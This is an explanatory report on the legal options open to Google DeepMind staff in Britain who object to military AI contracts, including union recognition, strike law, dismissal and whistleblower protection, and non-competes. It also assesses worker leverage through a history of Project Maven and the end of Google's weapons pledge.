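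If a union loses its bid for recognition, the CAC cannot accept another application from it for substantially the same group until three years after accepting the first. This rule comes from *Statutory Recognition*, the CAC's guidance for applications made since 30 October 2026.

In October 2026, unions also gained a right to seek access to workplaces. Employers must let them use existing rooms and may not record the meetings or send a representative, according to Covington's *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026). Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026) reports that Google has already made an access agreement with a different union, Prospect, covering its British offices, including King's Cross in London. The agreement lets Prospect recruit there but does not oblige Google to bargain with anyone.

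### What Google would have to discuss

If the unions win, the law will require Google to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but not over military contracts or a right to refuse projects. According to Steinhorn, DeepMind's management already argues that staff cannot use collective bargaining to decide which contracts and technologies they work on, and management is right insofar as the law does not compel it to discuss these subjects.

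An American union could at least argue that an opt-out is a mandatory subject of bargaining. In Britain, the unions could probably come closest by negotiating over pay, proposing that nobody lose a bonus or a rise for declining a military project. DeepMind would have difficulty refusing to discuss that, but such a clause would not stop the company from disciplining or dismissing someone who declined.

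The two sides can agree to negotiate over more subjects, before or after the CAC decides. DeepMind could accept an ethics body or a right of refusal as part of a deal, but the unions would have to persuade or pressure it. If the sides cannot agree how to negotiate, the CAC can impose a legally enforceable procedure. The company would have to follow that procedure but would not have to accept the unions' proposals.

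The right of refusal would also not satisfy everyone who objects. Sofia Liguori, who resigned from DeepMind in October, had been working on ways for AI to make the electricity grid more efficient, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). She objected to what the rest of the company sold and had no military assignment of her own to refuse.

### Striking over a military contract

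A union does not need recognition to call a strike, and it may lawfully strike over more subjects than an employer must discuss. British strikers normally break their employment contracts, and the employer can sue a union that persuades them to strike. But the union is immune if it acts in pursuit of a "trade dispute" and follows the rules on ballots and notice.

Section 244 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* defines a trade dispute as one between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to listed subjects, including terms of employment, job duties, the allocation of work, discipline and union recognition. The list does not include the employer's choice of customers. A dispute over events abroad can qualify only if its outcome is likely to affect the people taking action in Britain in one of the listed ways. A dispute over civilian deaths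 in Gaza would not meet that condition, but one over an order to a London engineer to adapt a model for the Israeli army could.

The most relevant precedent is *BBC v Hearn* (1977), in which a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal held that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, said it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term under which its members need not work on broadcasts to South Africa, and the BBC had refused. The DeepMind staff's demand for a right to refuse projects is very close to that term.

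The unions could not rely on that remark alone. In *Universe Tankships* (1982), a judge in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated quarrel into a trade dispute merely by asking the employer to write its demand into contracts. Parliament also narrowed the definition that year, so a trade dispute now has to be wholly or mainly about employment terms, not just connected with them.

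The British rule is much stricter than the American rule in *Home Depot*, which requires only one workplace objective. If the DeepMind unions called a strike over all their present demands, Google would have a strong case that the strike's main purpose was to end the military contracts. A strike for the right of refusal alone would have a much better chance of legal protection. So would a strike over Google's refusal to recognise the unions, because recognition is on the statutory list.

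Political motives do not automatically make a strike unlawful. In 1998 a London hospital trust was planning to transfer work to private companies, and the union Unison called strikes to demand guarantees for the staff's terms of employment. According to a case summary by Old Square Chambers, a High Court judge stopped the strikes, finding that they had a "wholly political flavour". The Court of Appeal objected less to the union's political motives but still ruled against it, because the guarantees concerned future employers and people those employers had not yet hired. A clause in the contracts between DeepMind and its present staff would avoid that problem.

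The union must also win a ballot of the members it wants to call out. According to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*, since 18 February 2026 unions have had to give employers 10 days' notice of a strike instead of 14, and a successful ballot has authorised action for 12 months instead of six. The Act also provides for the repeal of the rule that at least half the members entitled to vote must do so. The government linked that repeal to the introduction of electronic voting, which Irwin Mitchell's *Trade unions* listed for August 2026. Until the repeal takes effect, a union needs a turnout of at least 50% as well as a majority.

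DeepMind staff have considered a less drastic tactic, the "research strike". Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* describes this as refusing work that would significantly improve core products such as the Gemini assistant, presumably while continuing their other work. In the United States that would be an unprotected partial strike. In Britain it is "action short of a strike", and the employer may not dismiss people for taking part if the union has a trade dispute and has followed the rules. Since February that protection has lasted as long as the action does, rather than 12 weeks.

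Research strikers could still lose their income. An employer may tell staff that it will not accept partial work, and then pay them nothing until they do their full job. If union members begin a research strike without their union's authorisation, the company can dismiss them, and they generally cannot claim unfair dismissal.

### Protection for one person

An employee who acts without a union can still rely on the law of unfair dismissal. She normally needs two years' service at present, but the Employment Rights Act reduces this to six months from 1 January 2027 and removes the cap on compensation. The cap is only a little over £120,000, so its removal matters to highly paid AI researchers. An employee needs no minimum service if the main reason for her dismissal was her political opinions, but she must still prove that the dismissal was unfair.

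Unfair dismissal law does not give an engineer a right to refuse military work. Disobeying a lawful instruction that falls within the job is misconduct, which can be a fair reason to dismiss her. But a tribunal also asks whether the employer acted reasonably. DeepMind might lose if it dismissed her without warning when another team had a vacancy for her.

British whistleblower law requires no minimum period of service and does not cap compensation. It protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that the information shows a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to health or safety, or certain other wrongs. The wrong can occur abroad, and foreign law can apply to it. Workers can claim protection most easily if they report to their employer, while disclosures to the press must meet stricter conditions.

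The third protection is for philosophical belief, which the Equality Act 2010 treats like religion. Under the test set by a 2009 tribunal decision, *Grainger v Nicholson*, the belief must be genuine, serious and coherent, concern a weighty aspect of human life, and be compatible with human dignity and the rights of others. An opinion based on the information currently available does not count, so the test would probably separate moral objections from doubts about safeguards, much as Title VII does.

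Even a highly political belief can qualify for protection. The University of Bristol dismissed David Miller, a professor of political sociology, in 2021 after he had called Zionism racist and violent (11KBW, *Anti-Zionist academic successful in claim for philosophical belief discrimination*). In February 2024 a tribunal held that his anti-Zionism was a protected belief, but its decision does not bind other tribunals. Lewis Silkin (2024) notes that everything at issue happened before the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023.

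An anonymous former DeepMind engineer is relying on all three protections in a claim against Google. Foxglove, a campaign group that supports the engineer, says in *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (2026) that the engineer criticised Google's work for the Israeli military in internal forums, emails and flyers, and helped organise a petition to restore the weapons pledge. Several hundred colleagues signed it. Foxglove says Google dismissed the engineer in October 2025 after they distributed more flyers and posters. Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* gives the month as September. DeepMind told the magazine that this account "does not accurately reflect the facts" and that it would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions in line with its policies.

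The whistleblowing claim is that the engineer was warning Google about a breach of its legal duty to prevent genocide. Google can reply that international law places this duty on states, not companies. That may not defeat the claim, because the Court of Appeal held in *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007) that a whistleblower who is wrong about the law can still be protected if the belief was reasonable. The flyers may be a bigger difficulty, because they were addressed to colleagues, who are not necessarily "the employer", and their accusation of complicity may express an opinion without disclosing any information.

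The discrimination claim rests on the belief that nobody should be complicit in war crimes. A tribunal could easily accept that as a philosophical belief, but it would still have to decide why Google dismissed the engineer. If the reason was the belief itself, Google loses. If the reason was how the engineer expressed it, for instance by ignoring rules on leaflets, the tribunal must decide whether dismissal was a proportionate response.

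A worker who refuses an assignment because of a belief has a different argument. Britain has no exact equivalent of the American duty to accommodate religion, but a rule that puts people who share a belief at a disadvantage is unlawful unless the employer can justify it. DeepMind would have to justify requiring every engineer to accept any project, and its size would count against it, as it would under *Groff*.

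### Leaving, and speaking afterwards

British courts enforce reasonable non-competes, so a DeepMind researcher in London may not be able to move to a rival as quickly as one in California. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind imposed six-month non-competes on some staff who worked on Gemini and year-long ones on some senior researchers, and that it paid some of them while they waited. DeepMind said it used such clauses selectively.

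Long notice periods have a similar effect. DeepMind can put a departing researcher on "garden leave", where she stays at home on full pay until her notice expires. She is still an employee during that time, so she cannot start work for a competitor. She also still owes DeepMind loyalty, which makes it risky to campaign against its contracts.

For someone who objects to military work, a paid year off is a fairly comfortable way to leave. But a team that threatens to leave together for a rival has less leverage, because the rival would have to wait up to a year for people whose knowledge may soon be out of date. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is very worried about losing staff, who are hard to replace. If the team resigned, the company would still lose their work, even if no competitor gained it immediately.

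Governments have proposed restricting non-competes but have not enacted any of the proposals. In 2023 the Conservative government announced a three-month limit. In November 2025 the Labour government asked for views on several options, including limiting their length, banning them completely and banning them for people who earn less than a set salary. The salary-based ban would not help most AI researchers. The Employment Rights Act 2025 does not restrict non-competes.

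DeepMind's contracts also contained a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Liguori published hers when she resigned, so she took a legal risk by criticising Google's military work. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reported on 5 November that the company would ease the terms for new staff. By 1 December, according to Steinhorn, it was also considering amending existing contracts. British law voids such a clause where it would prevent a protected whistleblowing disclosure. Merely arguing that Google should not sell to the Pentagon is not a protected disclosure, so for a former employee who does this, the wording of any amended contract matters more than the statute.

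## How staff pressure reaches a decision, and how to tell whether it did

The law may protect engineers who object to a military contract, but it rarely makes the company give up the contract, which is a decision for managers. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, borrows a definition of bargaining power from labour economics, in which a side is strong if it can make disagreement harmful to the other side and can avoid or withstand the harm to itself. Staff can harm the company by withholding their skills, making it harder to hire and keep people, revealing facts, or damaging its reputation. They can also persuade executives without doing any harm.

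How much pressure workers need depends on what they want. *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) quotes a rule from the union organiser Jane McAlevey: "High concession costs require high power." A petition that persuades a company to drop a small pilot project may not persuade it to leave the defence market.

### Withholding skills

Refusing to work has the most effect when the company needs those particular people soon. McAlevey's example is a pork factory where the workers who unloaded the hogs could stop the whole production line and block the nearby motorway with lorries. Most software products, however, keep running if engineers stop fixing bugs, and the damage appears slowly as rivals improve.

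AI researchers were scarce, which gave them bargaining power. Belfield cites estimates of the talent pool ranging from about 22,000 to 300,000 people, and salaries of $300,000 to $500,000 for specialists with little experience. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said in 2019 that "the best thing AI researchers can do is vote with their feet". Belfield expected this power to shrink if universities trained more people or if companies moved from research to implementation, which needs skills that are less rare.

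Adapting an existing model for a secure network is mostly implementation work. Google could have replaced even the engineers who refused to build the air gap in 2018, since press reports described the feature as not very difficult technically. Boag and colleagues think the refusal influenced managers because the engineers were influential and Google did not want to alienate them. The job market for tech workers has also worsened. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025), a study of organising in the industry, cites reports of thousands of layoffs at companies that were spending more on AI.

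A finished model is a bigger obstacle to objectors than replacement staff. Once the Pentagon has a working model on its own network, it can keep using it after the people who trained it stop work. The objectors can withhold only updates and later versions. That may matter because models date quickly, but the company can still supply the general model that other staff are improving for everybody. To prevent this, objectors would have to stop improving the main product, as in the "research strike" that DeepMind staff have considered.

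### Threatening recruitment and retention

Companies compete for skilled people, and Boag and colleagues believe that the fear of losing them helped some early open letters succeed. A threat to leave works best if rivals want the staff who make it, those staff have somewhere more acceptable to go, and managers expect others to follow. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. The question covered every kind of harm, so the survey does not show how many would leave over weapons.

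The threat to quit fails if rivals sell to the same customer or if enough applicants do not mind the work. It also weakens as objectors leave, because fewer remain to sign the next petition and their replacements probably joined knowing about the contract.

Surveys suggest that companies can find staff willing to do military work. *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes a survey emailed to about 4,000 AI professionals at US companies, of whom 160 responded. Of those who gave a view on Pentagon-funded AI projects, 38% were positive, nearly 40% neutral and less than a quarter negative.

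In an experiment where each participant read about one hypothetical contract, willingness to work on it depended heavily on the project. Of the 21 people who read about a project to predict extreme weather for US disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% of the 19 who read about a project on augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers in combat. The most common response to a battlefield contract was to avoid working on it, and few people would have protested publicly or resigned.

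RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, ran a larger survey. Ryseff gave the rise in employee activism as part of the background in the recruitment plan in *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence*. According to Executive Gov (2022), RAND surveyed 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021, and at least a third of those at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* adds that 71% of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised.

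Neither survey is a reliable measure of what the whole profession thinks. The response rate was 4% for the CSET survey, according to its original report, and 1.1% for RAND's. Both surveys also predate the war in Gaza and the 2026 agreements. But a company does not need most of its engineers to agree to military work. If 42% of 1,000 engineers would accept a battlefield project that needs 40 people, managers have 420 to choose from. The other 580 could stop the project only if they included people with skills that nobody else had, or if they refused other work as well.

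### Revealing facts to the press

Staff cannot oppose a contract they do not know about, and many do not know who pays for their work. Only 17% of the people Aiken and colleagues asked always knew who funded a project. At Google, the large protests over Project Maven and over Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, came after each project became public in 2018.

To have an effect, a disclosure has to contain something new that outsiders can check, and it has to reach people who can act on it, such as colleagues, customers or legislators. Belfield notes that non-disclosure agreements keep many technology workers quiet even after they leave. Classification is a stronger barrier because it covers the facts most likely to change opinion, such as what a model did in a particular strike. The government can also prevent a scandal over the existence of an agreement by announcing it, as the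 Pentagon did with the agreements of May 2026.

### Damaging the company's reputation

Bad publicity hurts a company most when the public can switch to a competitor. Belfield argues that Google is more exposed than Palantir, a data-analysis company that depends on fewer, larger clients. But even a company with many individual users may not lose enough of them to change its decision. In 2019 hundreds of employees of GitHub, a code-sharing site owned by Microsoft, asked it to cancel a contract with US immigration enforcement, and more than 700 outside developers supported them. GitHub, which had tens of millions of users, kept the contract.

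Amazon gave way over selling facial recognition to the police, but only after pressure from staff and many others. In 2018, researchers published evidence that such systems made more errors on women and people with darker skin. Civil rights groups campaigned against Amazon's product, and 500 employees signed a letter that June. Amazon suspended police use two years later, when millions of people were protesting over George Floyd's murder and one day after IBM said it would leave the market. Boag and colleagues reasonably conclude that the earlier work meant companies had a concession ready to offer, but it is much less clear what the employees' letter contributed.

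### Giving arguments to sympathetic executives

According to the research Belfield uses, experts are most persuasive when the issue is new and uncertain, and when they can reach the people who decide, have good data, act early and largely agree with each other. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024), in *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, add that workers often know a system's weaknesses better than their managers do. In 1986, for example, 14 employees of the telephone company AT&T and 30 other computer scientists told President Reagan in a letter that the software for his planned missile defence would contain too many errors to be used responsibly.

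An argument about reliability can help an executive who already has doubts, since "our model fails in these conditions" is easier to raise in a meeting than "I think this is wrong". It helps less if every executive with a say wants the contract. It can also backfire, because the company may fix the fault and deliver a better targeting model. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan argue that companies' ethics teams are limited too, because the company employs the ethicists and so controls how they apply their expertise to its business.

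Belfield also describes staff as possible "veto players", people whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. In 2020, he wrote, AI researchers generally did not work on lethal autonomous weapons, and changing that required the government, managers and staff all to agree. Staff had a veto only if managers could not get the work done without them. A veto also only preserves the status quo, which now includes eight companies' agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks. Managers at those companies can keep the contracts by doing nothing, so staff who object need others to agree to a change.

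### Four questions to ask about a protest

Anyone who says that a protest changed a decision should be able to answer four questions.

1. Did the decision follow the protest, and did it give the protesters what they asked for?
2. What else could explain it, such as cost, a technical problem, a new government or pressure from outside the company?
3. Did it last?
4. Did the military obtain the same service from somebody else?

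In October 2018, after months of protest, Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It is hard to tell how much staff pressure contributed. Poulson (2019), in *Legislators should support whistle-blower protections to prevent limitations on collective action*, calls direct action by technology workers "undeniably effective". Yet Poulson, a scientist who had resigned from Google over Dragonfly, gives two reasons for the withdrawal: the end of Google's work on Maven and the company's inability to complete the required federal certifications. Federal security rules required the air gap that Google's engineers had refused to build, so even the certification problem, which seems purely technical, may have been partly due to staff pressure.

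The fourth question is easier to answer. Microsoft employees also asked their company not to bid, but it bid anyway and won the contract in October 2019.

A protest can fail on the fourth question and still matter to the people who took part. Some only want to avoid doing the work themselves, and others may be satisfied if they delay a weapon or make it more expensive. The questions also don't cover contracts that managers never pursue because they expect staff to object.

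### The missile-defence pledge

In 1985 physicists at the University of Illinois and Cornell University began collecting signatures for a pledge not to seek or accept research money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile-defence programme. By the following spring about 6,500 scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half the faculty in the 20 leading US physics departments.

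The signers withheld their own labour and gave opponents in Congress evidence that many experts distrusted the programme. Congress repeatedly approved less money than Reagan requested, but this cannot be attributed to the pledge alone, because Congress was also worried about the budget deficit, the treaty limiting missile defences, and whether the technology would work. Spending on the programme still more than doubled between 1985 and 1987.

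The Pentagon did not depend on the professors who signed. Weapons laboratories and defence companies did most of the work, and officials said they were still receiving more proposals from university researchers than they could fund. Professors who had other grants or worked in an unrelated field also risked fairly little by signing. They were declining to apply for money, whereas an AI engineer who refuses an assignment is disobeying an employer.

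### The engines at East Kilbride

In March 1974 Bob Fulton, an inspector at the Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, Scotland, refused to work on engines from the Chilean air force's Hawker Hunter jets. Jets of that type had bombed the presidential palace in Santiago during General Pinochet's coup six months earlier. Fulton's colleagues and their union supported him, and the overhaul stopped. The engines stayed at the factory, some of them rusting in crates outside, until lorries took them away one night in 1978.

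This refusal kept Chile from using those engines for about four years. The effect is easy to trace to the protest because the workers had the engines in their plant and would not repair them. Jet engines need regular skilled overhauls, and few plants could do the work. The workers also had a strong union, so managers could not simply give the job to another worker.

It is less certain how much the refusal weakened the air force. The documentary *Nae Pasaran* (2018) argues that the refusal helped ground much of the Hunter fleet, but other restrictions on arms sales to Chile may also have made the planes harder to keep flying. The workers kept some engines out of use, as they intended, but they did not cut the regime off from military aircraft. The air force received new F-5 fighters from the United States in 1976, and Pinochet stayed in power until 1990.

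The most important difference for AI workers is that Chile had to send its engines back to the people who objected to repairing them, while a military customer that already has a model on its own computers does not have to send it back to the company's staff. The nearest equivalent to the engines would be a model that stopped working properly unless the company's own engineers maintained it every few weeks.

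### What researchers have counted

Academic studies describe technology workers' protests much better than they measure the results. Belfield discusses three groups of examples from 2013 to 2019, on autonomous weapons, AI safety and ethics, and organising inside companies. He chose them to illustrate his argument and does not claim they are representative.

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan searched news archives for collective action in the technology industry and found more than 300 cases between 2010 and 2020. Twenty-five concerned AI, and ten of those opposed particular contracts. Boag and colleagues took 139 entries labelled "ethics" from the same archive and divided them into 150 actions. Of these, 73 were letters or petitions, 13 were protest meetings and 11 were protest strikes. They found no strike by a majority of a company's staff.

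Boag and colleagues also write that campaigns by 1% to 3% of a company's workers sometimes won in 2017 and 2018, and that companies have since learned to wait for the bad press to pass. Abdalla agrees that victories have become rarer, and blames retaliation and contracts that bar companies from cancelling because of staff pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that Google employees appeared to have limited leverage after the new Pentagon agreement. These judgements are plausible, but neither academic study recorded whether each action it listed succeeded. Early campaigns may also have won more often because they asked for concessions that were easier to grant.

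Recent work has not filled this gap. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) argues that AI researchers and engineers can cause geopolitical change, but it is a conceptual paper and does not measure how often they do.

Researchers cannot use lists of reported protests to work out how often protests succeed. Suppose employees object to 50 contracts and their companies drop five. If newspapers report all five successes but only ten of the 45 failures, a third of the protests on a list based on press reports will be successes, though the true rate is one in ten. The list will also omit contracts that companies dropped without any protest, which researchers would need for comparison. The choice of archive greatly affects which actions a list includes. Abdalla's list of actions at Google and Microsoft overlapped by only about 40% with the one that Nedzhvetskaya and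 Tan compiled.

*No Simple Fix* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) did record outcomes, though for a different kind of dispute. It examined 71 reported incidents between 2008 and 2023 in which AI harmed workers, for instance by scheduling or assessing them unfairly. Employers fixed about a quarter of them. They fixed six of the seven cases in which an algorithm managed workers who were hard to replace and those workers responded. This supports the idea that scarce skills give workers power, but seven cases are very few, and an employer gives up much less by correcting a faulty schedule than by losing a Pentagon contract.

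The same study warns that complaints made inside a company usually become public only if the company has resolved them, because workers whose complaints fail tend to move on to a lawsuit or the press. With military work, the bias could go the other way, so that successful complaints are the ones that stay hidden. If a manager drops a bid because senior engineers object privately, both sides may prefer to keep it quiet, and the protest will leave no record in any archive.

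## Google and Project Maven, 2018 to 2025

The dispute over Project Maven is unusually well documented because employees leaked the sales team's emails as well as accounts of their own protest. Readers can compare what Google's executives hoped for and feared in 2017 with what they did a year later.

### The contract before the protest

In September 2017 Google agreed to supply Maven, through the contractor ECS Federal, with AI that could identify objects in drone footage. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, telling colleagues that the company would receive $15 million over 18 months. She expected spending to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took the $250 million as Google's future revenue, though Black may have meant the whole programme's budget.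 Both sums were small compared with the 2018 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was about $137 billion.

Black seems to have cared more about what the deal could lead to. She said it was "directly related" to the Pentagon's plan to move its computing to the cloud, apparently meaning the $10 billion JEDI contract. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless".

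Fei-Fei Li, Google Cloud's chief scientist, warned that the deal would be "red meat to the media". Under the contract, neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent. Black predicted that the news would get out anyway and suggested that Google announce it on its own terms, but the company never did.

### Nine engineers and 4,000 signatures

In early 2018, nine Google cloud engineers refused to build an air gap, which physically separates one customer's computers from the others on a network. Government agencies that handle secrets often want one. Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, listened to the engineers' objections and said the company would postpone the feature, according to one source in BNN Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). Another source said only that the group had reduced the feature's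 scope.

In 2013, when several engineers threatened to resign over allegations that Google had helped with government surveillance, Hölzle told them he supported them. Current and former employees told Bloomberg that the nine engineers' refusal helped set off the larger protests over Maven.

Most staff outside the cloud division first heard about Maven in February 2018, when questions about it spread on internal message boards. The press reported the contract in March. By 4 April, more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter of protest, according to *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018). They wanted Google to cancel the contract and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". They did not ask for a right to opt out, so the NLRA would probably have given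 them little protection.

Google replied that its work was "non-offensive" and that most people had signed before it had a chance to explain the project, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. People kept signing after the explanation, and the total passed 4,000, or about 5% of full-time staff. At least a dozen employees resigned. One of them, the software developer Tyler Breisacher, complained that managers had not been clear about the contract or how the military was using Google's software. Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* describes an open letter in which more than 90 academics also asked Google to leave Maven.

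### Why Google let the contract lapse

On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told her staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). She also said that the backlash had been terrible for the company and that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today. Three people described these remarks to the news site Gizmodo, and Boing Boing's *Citing bad publicity and internal dissent, Google announces it won't renew contract* (2018) reproduces them. The remarks are the best available evidence of Google's motive, but they are second-hand, and Greene was speaking to employees she wanted to calm.

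"Backlash" could mean the press as well as the staff. The Intercept (2018) had revealed the sales team's hopes for the contract only a day earlier. The leak probably affected the timing of the decision more than the decision itself, because Google was already drafting principles on AI, and a spokesperson had said that they would rule out its use in weaponry.

Executives were worried about the press. Greene had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. In an email on 8 June, she admitted that this figure was wrong and said she had not corrected it earlier because the correction would have leaked and started another "press cycle".

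Staff pressure and press coverage also strengthened each other, since employees gave reporters information and each new story reached colleagues who had not known about the contract. Staff pressure was probably more important. It came first, and *Google will not renew Pentagon contract that upset employees* (Wakabayashi and Shane, 2018) reported that Google hoped to "head off a rebellion by employees". Nothing in the leaked emails suggests that Google was unhappy with the money or that the technology had failed.

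The signers did not get the cancellation they asked for. Greene wrote in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018) that the company "honors its contracts", and Google worked on Maven for another nine months.

### The AI Principles

Google published its AI Principles on 7 June 2018. It promised not to design or deploy AI in weapons, or in other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury (quoted in The Quint). It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Greene wrote that the company had worked closely with its leading AI researchers on the principles, so some staff influenced the text by advising executives as well as by protesting.

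The pledge was much narrower than the one in the letter. SecurityWeek's *Google Won't Use Artificial Intelligence for Weapons* reported that Google said it would continue to work with the military in many other areas, including cybersecurity. Google could have argued that the principles allowed a contract like Maven, which it had called non-offensive and which Greene said was meant to save lives. Greene's separate promise not to seek follow-on contracts took Google out of the project.

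The principles also had no obvious means of enforcement. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reported that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not explain how anyone would hold Google to them, beyond making them public. Google set up internal reviews, but it could change the principles at any time.

### The withdrawal from JEDI

Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quotes the two reasons Google gave for withdrawing from the JEDI competition in October 2018. The company could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles, and parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. Google held "Moderate" approval under FedRAMP, the federal security standard for cloud services, while Amazon and Microsoft held "High" approval.

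Google also disliked the Pentagon's plan to choose a single supplier. Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract* reports that Google said it would have bid for "portions" of the contract if several companies could have shared it. Fortune (2018) noted that other bidders wanted the same change. Google was evidently willing to do some of the work, which makes its ethical reason less convincing as the main explanation for its withdrawal.

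Staff pressure delayed the air gap and may also have added to the certification problem by ending the work on Maven, which had been speeding up Google's approval. Google withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, but the Pentagon cancelled that contract in 2021, and in December 2022 Google became one of four companies sharing its replacement, worth up to $9 billion.

About 20,000 Google workers walked out on 1 November 2018, less than a month after the JEDI decision. The walkout was chiefly about sexual harassment, and followed a *New York Times* report that Google had paid $90 million to a departing executive accused of misconduct. Some legal writing also treats it as a protest over technology. Silbermann, for example, lists among its issues the ethics of how Google's technologies are deployed and by whom. Because harassment was the main issue, the turnout is weak evidence of how many employees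 would stop work over a military contract. The walkout also had a much stronger claim to protection under the NLRA than the Maven letter, because harassment at work is plainly a matter of working conditions.

### Who took over the work

In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) obtained an email about the end of the contract from Kent Walker, Google's senior vice-president for global affairs. Walker wrote that an unnamed technology company was taking over and would run some of the work on Google's ordinary cloud computing service, but not on its AI services. Google had helped with the transition, and its internal ethics reviewers had approved the new supplier. So Google stopped developing AI for Maven but continued to provide some of the project's computing.

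Google's algorithms also remained in use. Another company maintained them for the Pentagon until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven. The Intercept (2019) reported that by July 2019 some Google employees worried that their employer was still indirectly helping to bring AI to the Pentagon through financial and technological support for other firms.

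Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven day to day, had hoped Google would build not only algorithms but also a kind of "Google Earth for war", a digital map that combined intelligence from many sources. Manson says in an interview, Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), that after Google decided not to renew its contract, Cukor flew to see Palantir and asked it to build the map. By Manson's account, Palantir then spent about six months, in competition with other companies, developing a pilot of what became the Maven Smart System.

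At the time, Palantir's business with the Pentagon appeared to be winding down. One member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life". The protest thus helped Palantir, which sought military work, replace Google, whose staff had objected to it.

### What Maven has become

Special forces in Somalia at first disconnected Maven's early software because they found it useless, and even after it improved, more than half its detections were wrong. From 2022, the Pentagon tested Maven on a larger scale in the war in Ukraine. A US Army corps used it to find Russian positions and passed the locations to Ukrainian forces, sending as many as 267 in a day.

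In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract with Palantir worth up to $480 million, and a year later it raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). The article also describes a memo of 9 March 2026 in which the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to make Maven a "program of record", with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September.

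By then Maven was the US military's main AI operating system, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026). Every regional and functional command had it, Manson says in Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (2026). Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, while the United States fought Iran. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026), said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

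The Google protesters understood Project Maven more accurately than the company publicly described it. Officials said at the time that Maven had nothing to do with targeting, but Manson found that it was intended for targeting from early on.

Feinberg's memo may also help whistleblowers. In it, he ordered the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency to hand over administration of the Maven Smart System to the Pentagon's AI office, which is not an intelligence agency. A Palantir engineer who reports a fault in the system may now find it easier to avoid the intelligence exception in Section 4701, although much of the data still comes from intelligence agencies.

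### The end of the weapons pledge

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its promise not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change in a blog post, writing that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security, among other aims. In place of the ban, Google promised "appropriate human oversight" and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. According to CNBC, Walker told staff that month that some of the strict prohibitions of 2018 did not suit the more nuanced discussions the company was now having.

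Those reasons could reflect a real change of opinion, because Russia had invaded Ukraine and AI had become far more capable since 2018. But the Pentagon had also become a much larger buyer of AI, and Google's rivals were already seeking its business, so Google had more to gain commercially. The published explanation does not show how much each of these factors mattered.

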